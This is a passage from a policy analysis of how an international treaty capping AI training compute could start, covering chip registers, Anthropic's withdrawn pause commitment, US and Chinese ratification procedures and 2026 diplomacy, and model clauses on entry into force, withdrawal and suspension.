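This clause works badly with national activation. The first country to start would have no fellow members, so it would have to presume denial for every other country. If the Netherlands went first, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would all be non-parties, and ASML would have no customers abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to cut off Britain and Japan along with China. American allies might join quickly to regain access to chips, but they could just as well see the cutoff as blackmail.

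SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that export controls aimed at particular countries weaken the older multilateral controls, which apply the same rules to every country. A ban on sales to all non-parties is easier to defend because any country can escape it by joining the treaty. That defence is more convincing once the treaty has several members.

A gentler approach is to begin with countries that already control exports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that they form a Secure Chips Agreement and later extend it to support international inspections. The United States is one of these countries, so the others would not have to defy it.

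### Anthropic's pause commitment

No country has capped its own AI training, but Anthropic, a leading AI company, promised to pause under certain conditions and later withdrew the promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

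The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

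In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protection against theft by the most capable states. The research organisation RAND considers such protection impossible at present.

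The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety commitments from any AI lab as worthless. They have a point, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it ever had to act on it. Rivals have little reason to make a similar promise if they see one abandoned when it becomes hard to keep.

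This is evidence against one-sided caps, but it applies less well to countries than to companies. Anthropic cannot restrain OpenAI or Google, which are among its closest competitors. The American government could restrain all three at once, leaving only foreign rivals to worry about, and they are several months behind. Leaving a treaty is also more public and usually slower than rewriting a company policy.

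Other parts of Anthropic's policy did spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic also acted alone in May 2025 to introduce its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and governments might have passed similar laws anyway. But the parts others copied were reporting and affordable safeguards, which didn't require anyone to give up a lead.

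The current policy makes a similar division. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months whatever its competitors do. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It will also delay one if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

### Duties worth having alone

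A compute treaty contains many duties besides the cap, and a country could usefully start with some of them whatever its rivals did.

A register of chips is the best example. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to list the location, type and number of its chips in every cluster above the size limit, and update the list every 90 days. Outsiders know little of this. Epoch AI knows who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten it has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of them. Since the United States has most of the world's compute, an American register alone would fill much of that gap.

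A register of data centres could help spies and saboteurs. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with missile sites, so they classified the coordinates they exchanged under the START I treaty. Some governments may also refuse to list chips in military data centres.

Early starters could also develop the inspection methods that everyone else will need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that can reliably report their own use to a suspicious rival. They think retrofitting existing chips would take another year or two. If that work begins only when the last major holder ratifies, the holders will all have to rely on inspectors inside data centres until the work is finished. One country could start now, though it would need a sceptical foreign partner to find the weaknesses.

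Middle powers are well placed to help with this, even if they cannot stop the race. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes should audit the most powerful models, with authority to pause their development. They list institutes in the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, the United States and the EU. The middle powers among them could agree on common methods and train inspectors before either superpower joined. They would still need American or Chinese companies to let their inspectors in, because they have few frontier models of their own to audit.

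Barnett argues for early action of this kind because some losses are hard to undo. Governments that refuse inspections can later accept them, but they would struggle to find millions of chips already spread across unrecorded sites, and they cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm. Barnett also warns that governments may stockpile chips if they expect a future ban. An early register would make stockpiling easier to notice, provided it covered the countries involved.

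| Duty | Value if one country starts alone | Who else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | High for a large holder | Nobody |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Useful to its own government | Nobody |
| Developing ways to monitor chips | High | A sceptical partner for testing |
| Foreign inspections | Moderate | At least one other country |
| Denying chips to non-parties | Low, except for the United States and perhaps Taiwan | The other suppliers |
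| Limits on AI research | Low, since researchers can move | Most countries with frontier researchers |
| Cap on training | A delay no longer than the country's lead | Its nearest rivals |

Inspection becomes much more valuable when a second country joins, as Argentina and Brazil found, because each country can then see what it gets in return for being inspected. With a cap, it also matters which country joins. Canada, for example, could join the United States in a cap without changing how soon Chinese developers caught up.

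Starting with less burdensome duties, such as registering chips, could reduce what a country loses under a later cap. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for registration, which would use up more than half of a seven-month lead. If the United States had already registered its chips, it could start the cap and the checks on the same day.

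## Would the United States and China ratify, and how soon?

A compute treaty depends on both the United States and China ratifying it, because a training cap adopted by only one would hurt that country considerably and slow AI very little. Neither government has proposed such a cap, and in November 2026 Donald Trump spoke out against regulating AI at all. The legal procedures are a smaller obstacle. If both leaders wanted a treaty, China could probably ratify within a few months and the United States within a year.

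### How the United States binds itself

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. When all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both parties.

Republican presidents have won Senate approval for arms control treaties more easily than Democratic ones. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5, and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty on nuclear warheads by 95 to 0. It approved Barack Obama's New START treaty by 71 to 26 in 2010, and all 26 opponents were Republicans. If Trump came to favour a compute treaty, he could probably win over most Republican senators, which a Democratic successor might not be able to do.

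A congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in both houses, although it usually takes 60 senators to end debate on a bill. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. This route would suit a compute limit because Congress would probably have to legislate anyway, since a treaty does not always give officials the power to regulate companies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law implementing it domestically until October 1998, and international inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000.

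The president can also conclude an executive agreement without a new vote, relying on presidential powers or existing laws. Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way, and in 2013 the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury on the day it signed, since American law already covered its requirements. But under a 1961 arms control law, only a treaty or an act of Congress can commit the country to limit its armaments in a "militarily significant manner". A cap that covered the Pentagon's own training runs might well fall under that law. An executive agreement could more safely cover incident warnings, advance notice of large training runs and shared testing methods.

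If the treaty's text accepts "acceptance or approval" as well as ratification, as the Paris Agreement's does, the president's choice of route makes no difference to other governments, because an executive agreement counts towards the entry condition just as ratification would.

The United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Trump left Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It could protect a compute treaty in the same way, but no court has tested the NATO law. An American law that capped training would be more durable than the treaty, because it would stay in force until Congress repealed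 it.

### How China binds itself

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, submits treaties to it and can approve lesser agreements itself. A treaty that capped compute and allowed foreign inspectors would almost certainly need the committee's approval.

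The committee very rarely rejects anything the Communist Party's leaders want, so a treaty Xi Jinping had signed could pass at the committee's next session. The leaders can also leave a treaty with the committee indefinitely. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996 and has said since about 2000 that the committee is considering it, but the committee has never voted on it.

China's handling of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that it may time its ratification of a compute treaty to match the American one. The Standing Committee approved the convention in December 1996, but China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the day after the Senate's vote and the same day as the United States. The convention took effect four days later, so China may simply have been meeting that date. Still, a similar approach to a compute treaty would let Beijing finish its domestic procedure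 early without being bound before Washington.

| Route | Who must agree | What it could carry | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| US treaty | President and two-thirds of senators | A cap and inspections | President gives notice |
| US congressional-executive agreement | President and both houses | A cap, inspections and the law to enforce them | President gives notice, but the law stays until repealed |
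| US executive agreement | President | Warnings, notifications, shared testing | President gives notice |
| Chinese ratification | Standing Committee | A cap and inspections | Standing Committee decides |
| Chinese State Council approval | State Council | Warnings, notifications, shared testing | State Council decides |

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They agreed on new AI safety talks in Beijing in May, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). An earlier round under Joe Biden was a single meeting in Geneva in 2024.

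On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks. This is discouraging for supporters of a compute treaty, which would have to deal with chips before almost anything else.

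The visit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) each announced both in a few lines, the latter using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

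In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Work on both topics would help prepare for inspections. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

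Trump was blunter on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first version would cover domestic laws as well as treaties, while the second is aimed at international rules. An international compute cap would be unwelcome either way, though Trump also said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

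Xi sounded more willing to cooperate when the two met that day. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. He did not propose a limit on training.

The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account of the meeting includes Xi's general line about human control but doesn't mention a military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has said how the agreement would work. Even if both governments mean it, they give up little, because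 neither is likely to want software starting a war by itself.

In the same interview, Bessent said American AI companies' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will see a shared cap as giving up its protection. AsiaOne also reports that the Commerce Department had just tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

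China might have its own objections to a cap. It has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and it could make the same argument about its share of the world's AI chips. It also tends to suspend talks over Taiwan. In July 2024 it broke off nuclear arms control discussions with the United States because of American weapons sales to the island. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen, so a dispute over the island could also stop a compute negotiation.

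Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are expected to focus on tariffs. The title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues "Don't count them out either", which seems about right. In two months they went from a proposed alert system to a promise about military AI, and neither step needed approval from either country's legislature.

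### China's world AI body and the United Nations

China has put more effort into international AI institutions than the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The plan emphasised common rules and wider access to AI for developing countries, but did not include a cap on training. A body built to spread AI would need a very different mandate to enforce a compute limit, and the United States would probably not accept inspectors from an organisation based in Shanghai.

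In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their work excludes military AI, and the panel may not tell governments what policies to adopt. The panel could still give governments a shared account of the risks, much as climate scientists did before the climate treaties. In September 2025 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's appointments.

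If the United States ever accepts a compute limit, the limit will more likely come from talks with China than from the UN. A treaty the two governments wrote together would also need far fewer ratifications to enter into force.

### Could the United States enforce a limit at home?

The Trump administration has intervened against particular AI models while opposing regulation. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model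 Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The American government can take a model off the market quickly, but export controls may not let it stop a training run. They apply to sending technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it, and an American company could train a model at home without doing either. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs, which suggests that existing law could support a register. A cap would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress passed a law for it.

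Secrecy could be another problem. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not say how the voluntary framework works. China would be unlikely to accept a compute limit that American officials applied through private arrangements with companies.

Members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

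- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty would need, because evaluators inside the companies could also check training runs. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028, weeks before Trump leaves office. If a law like this were already in force, a president could join a matching treaty by executive agreement, as Obama did with the mercury convention. Without such a law, the United States could ratify a cap and then spend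 a year or more working out how to apply it.

### How long ratification takes

Past agreements between Washington and Moscow are the best guide to how long two rivals take to bring an arms limit into force.

| Agreement | Signed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 4 months |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 4 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Jul 1974 | Dec 1990 | 16 years |
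| SALT II | Jun 1979 | Never | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 6 months |
| START I | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 3 years 4 months |
| START II | Jan 1993 | Never | – |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | May 2002 | Jun 2003 | 12 months |
| New START | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 10 months |

Five of the nine treaties entered into force within about a year. Unforeseen events disrupted most of the others. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after SALT II was signed, and it broke up five months after START I was signed, which left four countries to sort out who had inherited the Soviet obligations. A compute treaty would face the same kind of risk until it entered into force.

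These figures leave out the negotiations, which took nine years for START I. They may also make ratification look easier than it would be with China, because the United States and China have never signed a treaty limiting each other's weapons. Their 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear trade is a discouraging precedent. It entered into force within five months, but Congress had made exports depend on a presidential certification about China's conduct on proliferation, and no president gave one until 1998.

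The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, is the closest of the nine to a compute cap. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The two governments could not agree on how to measure each other's explosions, and the Senate approved the treaty, 98 to 0, only after they added better methods of verification in 1990. Both countries had said they would keep to the limit from 1976, although the United States later said the Soviet Union had probably broken it. The limit did not become obsolete during the wait, because a 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as in 1974, but a limit in FLOP would become outdated over that much time.

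### What a two-year wait does to a threshold

Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train when the treaty is signed, and that negotiators cap training at 10^24 FLOP to leave a hundredfold margin. The table shows how much compute the same capability would take later, under Ho and colleagues' slower and faster estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Time since signature | Compute needed halves every 8 months | Compute needed falls sixfold a year |
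|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, the hundredfold margin shrinks to about 13-fold at the slower rate and less than threefold at the faster one. The cap offers no protection once the margin is gone, so a two-year wait would use up 45 to 78 percent of its useful life before it bound anyone. To keep the original margin, the parties would have to start with a cap of about 1.3 × 10^23 at the slower rate or 2.8 × 10^22 at the faster one.

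These calculations assume that progress continues at a steady rate and helps small training runs as much as large ones, and either assumption may be wrong. They also leave out growth in the number of chips, which would give inspectors several times as much hardware to track after two years. Even so, the treaty would take effect with a number chosen for an earlier generation of AI.

Changing the cap before the treaty enters into force could reopen ratification. If the cap is in the main text, lowering it would require an amendment, which the US president would normally have to take back to the Senate. Drafters could instead put the cap in a technical annex that the parties can update more easily, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. But senators might object to approving a limit that officials could later tighten without them. Writing a schedule of falling caps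 into the original text would at least let both legislatures see what they were agreeing to.

### The case against hurrying

Starting the treaty early has little value if the United States and China have not joined, because nearly all frontier training would fall outside it. An early start could even do harm by letting governments say they had dealt with the problem. A text written without the two countries might also be one that neither could later accept, as happened with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

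Ratifying too early can also produce a treaty that nobody can verify. The US Senate waited years to approve the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, then did so unanimously because verification was finally good enough. If a legislature ratified a compute cap before the tools for monitoring chips worked, it might have to rely on a rival's word that the rival was complying.

This is a strong objection to a cap that starts without the two main powers, but they may not need long to ratify. The 1987 missile treaty entered into force less than six months after it was signed, even though it required intrusive inspections and eliminated whole classes of weapons. Its negotiators had settled the inspection rules before the leaders signed. The United States and China could also settle theirs early by testing their monitoring methods during the talks, and China's Standing Committee could approve the text while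 the Senate was still debating it. Neither step would help much while one of the two presidents opposes the whole idea.

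## Which clauses combine waiting with early activation?

A treaty's duties can start at different times and on different conditions. A compute treaty could require each country to register its chips as soon as it ratified, but delay the cap on training until both the United States and China had joined. Most of the clauses that would allow this have been tried in other treaties, and each has a weakness.

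### Naming the United States and China

Under a core-group condition, the cap would take effect once the United States and China had ratified, even if other countries had not. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT used this method with three named powers. For the compute cap, only two countries would have a veto, and nobody would have to measure a country's share of the world's chips.

An entry condition does not protect either power if the other leaves later. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, if any one of the five naval powers gave notice, the treaty would end for all of them two years later. A compute treaty could similarly keep its cap in force only while both powers remain parties.

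Other countries are at a disadvantage. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese members of the Executive Council can amend the agreement alone. Other parties may recommend changes, but the council can ignore them. Japan or France would therefore be accepting limits that two other governments could rewrite, and might prefer to see how those two behave first.

### Waiving some conditions but not others

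Partial waivers can create a core group without giving any country special status. If a treaty requires ratification by the United States, China and three smaller holders, the United States and China could each waive the condition for the smaller three but keep it for each other. The treaty would then enter into force for both on the day the second of them ratified.

OPANAL's treaty requires only that other states have deposited their ratifications, which a state can do without being bound by the treaty. Brazil ratified in 1968 but was not bound for another 26 years. If China ratified a compute treaty without waiving any of the conditions for entry into force, its ratification would satisfy the American condition, and the cap would bind the United States while China continued to wait for the smaller holders.

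Drafters could avoid this by letting a state insist that the cap also bind its rival. They would have to add that the cap takes effect for both states on the same day, or each would wait for the other to go first.

### Reporting first, the cap later

Tiered duties go further, because reporting and inspection would bind each country as soon as it ratified, while the compute cap would apply only once its rivals had ratified too. The ozone treaties followed a similar sequence. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) committed its parties to research and cooperation but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later.

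Scher and colleagues describe a comparable sequence in their hypothetical path to a full agreement. In the second stage, the United States and China would send each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not model files or algorithms.

The reporting duty could start with the largest clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s would take under two minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft requires approval. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster of 100 would take 117 days. The draft therefore gives smaller clusters longer to register, with 100 days for clusters of 100 H100s. A country that registered every cluster above 1,000 H100s within a month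 would cover the sites that could exceed the ceiling quickly.

One weakness is that the first country to report reveals more than its rival does. Another is that governments may never get to the second tier. The 1992 climate convention also began with reporting and general promises, and the first binding targets took effect only in 2005. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to copy the ozone model directly and would put the limits in place at the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later. That makes sense if the main powers are ready to accept limits, but otherwise the only alternative to starting with reporting is having nothing in force.

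### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can stop applying it by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless they have agreed otherwise.

Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it. Twenty-three countries negotiated the GATT in 1947, and eight of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, began applying it on 1 January 1948. It was supposed to enter into force fully once countries with 85 percent of the group's trade had accepted it, but acceptances never reached that level.

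GATT was easy to apply early partly because it required less at first. Governments had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and could leave on 60 days' notice. A compute treaty with the same exception for existing laws might achieve very little, since a government could argue that its laws gave it no power to stop a company's training run. Reporting rules would be a better candidate for early application, because governments are more likely to have the legal power to demand reports.

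The Energy Charter Treaty, signed in 1994, has made governments more careful about provisional application. Russia signed it and applied it provisionally but never ratified it, and announced in 2009 that it would not join. Former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which the Russian state had broken up, sued under the treaty anyway, and in 2014 an arbitration tribunal awarded them about $50 billion. Russia argued that its provisional duties did not include arbitration because Russian law did not allow such arbitration. A Dutch court agreed with Russia in 2016, an appeal court overturned that ruling in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025.

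Both treaties limited provisional duties by referring to each country's own laws, and the Yukos case depended on what such a limit meant. A compute treaty should instead list the articles that apply early.

Examples of provisional application in arms control are more encouraging. NATO countries and former members of the Warsaw Pact provisionally applied their treaty on conventional forces in Europe from July 1992, nearly four months before it entered into force. Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally in September 2013, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the convention entered into force for Syria. In both cases the provisional period was short and full membership was already expected. But if the US Senate were unlikely to approve a compute cap, senators would probably see provisional application as a way to bypass them.

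### What a signature requires

A state that signs but does not ratify still has a duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it can easily end that duty. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000, and in May 2002 the Bush administration sent the UN a short letter saying that the United States did not intend to join and had no legal obligations from its signature.

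The nuclear test ban shows what signatures can achieve, but also how little anyone can do about a suspected breach. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes every signatory as complying with the treaty. But in February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in 2020. Lederer reports that Donald Trump has accused both Russia and China of testing, and that both deny it.

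Governments sometimes voluntarily respect limits in a treaty they haven't ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the missile limits in SALT II until 1986, although the treaty never entered into force. Each could watch the other's missile silos by satellite, but training runs are much harder to monitor that way.

In a compute treaty, the drafters could replace the vague duty with a specific one, such as a ban on moving chips to undisclosed sites after signature. They would have to state that this article applies from signature, which makes it a limited form of provisional application. Such a duty would be most useful against the stockpiling and hiding of chips that a long wait encourages.

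### What the test-ban commission built

States can also build much of a verification system before the treaty takes effect. The test ban's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission on 19 November 1996, eight weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the Commission's total budget since 1997 at about $3.1 billion, with around 80 percent spent on verification. The Commission's 2025 budget was $139 million, roughly the price of 4,500 H100s.

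The treaty calls for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations pick up seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories had met the commission's standards, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Work had not started on 13 other stations. A station certified that year is in China, a treaty holdout.

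North Korea's six nuclear explosions have tested the network. The Arms Control Association estimates that it was about 60 percent complete in October 2006, when 22 seismic stations detected the first explosion. In February 2013, 94 seismic stations detected the third, and the CTBTO reported data to its members before North Korea announced the test. Stations in Japan and Russia later found radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

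For the sixth test, in 2017, the number of stations rose to 189, and the area where the explosion could have taken place shrank to 109 square kilometres, from 880 in 2006. The improvement came partly from the extra stations and partly from North Korea's much larger bomb.

The commission cannot inspect a suspicious site. It has a roster of about 240 trained inspectors and has held large practice inspections in Kazakhstan and Jordan, but no state can demand a real inspection until the treaty enters into force.

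This became a problem in the dispute over China. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the magnitude of the alleged explosion on 22 June 2020 at about 2.75. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) confirms that the network detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. But the network can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is about 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. These events were far smaller, so the data could not show what had caused them. Inspectors might have settled the question if China had let them in.

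A compute commission could start the same way, with every signatory as a member. It could agree on a format for chip registers, train inspectors, and test monitoring devices in data centres whose owners volunteered. American and Chinese engineers could work together on these tasks before either country had ratified the treaty.

A compute commission would still achieve less than the test-ban commission, because a training run gives off no signal equivalent to the one that lets seismometers abroad detect an explosion in North Korea, which never signed the test ban. It would also have to work much faster. The test-ban network took ten years to become 60 percent complete, although a compute commission would not need to build stations on remote islands.

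### Deadlines

A deadline clause lets the states that have ratified a treaty bring it into force without the others after a certain date. The test ban treaty has a weak version. Because it had not entered into force three years after it opened for signature, its ratifiers can hold conferences on how to speed up ratification. The conferences decide by consensus and cannot waive the requirement that a missing state ratify. There had been fourteen by September 2025.

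Agreements on commodities such as cocoa and timber have had stronger clauses of this kind. If too few governments have joined by a set date, those that have can meet and decide to put the agreement into force among themselves, in whole or in part. The 1994 tropical timber agreement took effect provisionally this way in January 1997.

A meeting of that kind may suit a compute cap less well than a timber agreement. A timber agreement can be of some use to its members without one large importer, but a cap that started without the United States or China would lack one of the two countries it most needed. The meeting would also give countries a second vote. In the laboratory experiments, players used such a vote to reject an agreement once they knew who was missing.

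The deadline would be hard to choose. A two-year wait could use up half or more of a cap's useful life as algorithms improve, but a six-month deadline might pass before the Senate had voted. A year seems a reasonable compromise. States that want to go ahead do not need a deadline if they have a waiver.

### Withdrawal and suspension

Countries will be more willing to start early if they can stop when a new rival appears. Finke bases the proposed four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time an outsider that already had enough chips would need to build a data centre for them. According to Epoch AI's data, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt should take twelve.

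Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no capable country remained outside the treaty.

Unlike Finke's clause, which is meant to let a country keep up with an outsider, the withdrawal terms in the draft by Scher and colleagues are meant to ensure that no country leaves in order to race. During its twelve months' notice, a departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the other parties could still take action against it, including military action. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting these terms unless they were very frightened of the technology.

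Suspension would probably need to be faster than withdrawal. If an outsider's construction project takes four months, a four-month notice period ends in time only if the party gives notice on the day building starts. If the party takes a month to detect the site, the period ends a month after the outsider has finished. With 30 days' notice, the party could resume training two months before the outsider finishes. A twelve-month project would leave enough time for either notice period.

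A short notice period is also easier to justify for suspension, because the parties can reverse a suspension. They could lift the cap but keep reporting and inspections, so each would still know roughly what the others were doing.

But construction time is the wrong measure if the outsider only has to switch an existing data centre to training. Satellites would then give the parties no warning, and even 30 days might be too slow.

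Deciding how much compute should make a country count as a new holder is also difficult. A country with 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million in 2025, could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks. If the trigger were 1,000 H100s, far too many countries would set it off. A trigger of 300,000 H100s would avoid false alarms, but a country with that many could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in four days.

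Evidence may also be unclear, as it was with the seismic events of 2020. If a party could suspend the cap on suspicion alone, one that no longer wanted to comply would soon find a pretext. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a party accused of cheating to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council calls for it. Those deadlines would allow a quick check, but a non-party has not agreed to them.

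### A sample clause

The following text combines several of these devices. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

1. From signature, a state does not move AI chips to undisclosed sites. This duty ends if the state announces that it will not ratify.
2. Thirty days after it ratifies, a state registers its large chip clusters and gives notice of large training runs. It admits inspectors from any other party that admits inspectors in return.
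3. The training cap starts for the United States and China thirty days after both have ratified. It starts for each other party on the same day, or thirty days after that party ratifies, if later. If the United States or China leaves the treaty, the cap ends for everyone.
4. A party may accept the cap earlier. It may name other states that must start on the same day, and may cancel its early acceptance on thirty days' notice.
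5. If a non-party passes the computing level in the annex after the cap has started, a party may suspend the cap for itself on thirty days' notice, once the treaty's technical body has confirmed the evidence. A suspension lasts ninety days and is renewable. Paragraph 2 continues to apply.

The cap on training compute would go in an annex because there is little agreement on the number. Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals with a firm ceiling put it anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. There is no deadline because paragraph 4 already lets willing countries begin.

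The table compares this clause with one that waits for every major holder and with a pure Tlatelolco waiver. It assumes that the required states are the United States, China and three smaller holders. In each of the first four rows, only the states named have ratified. In the waiver column, each of them has waived every condition. In the sample column, none has accepted the cap early. The last row starts with the cap already binding the United States and China under all three clauses.

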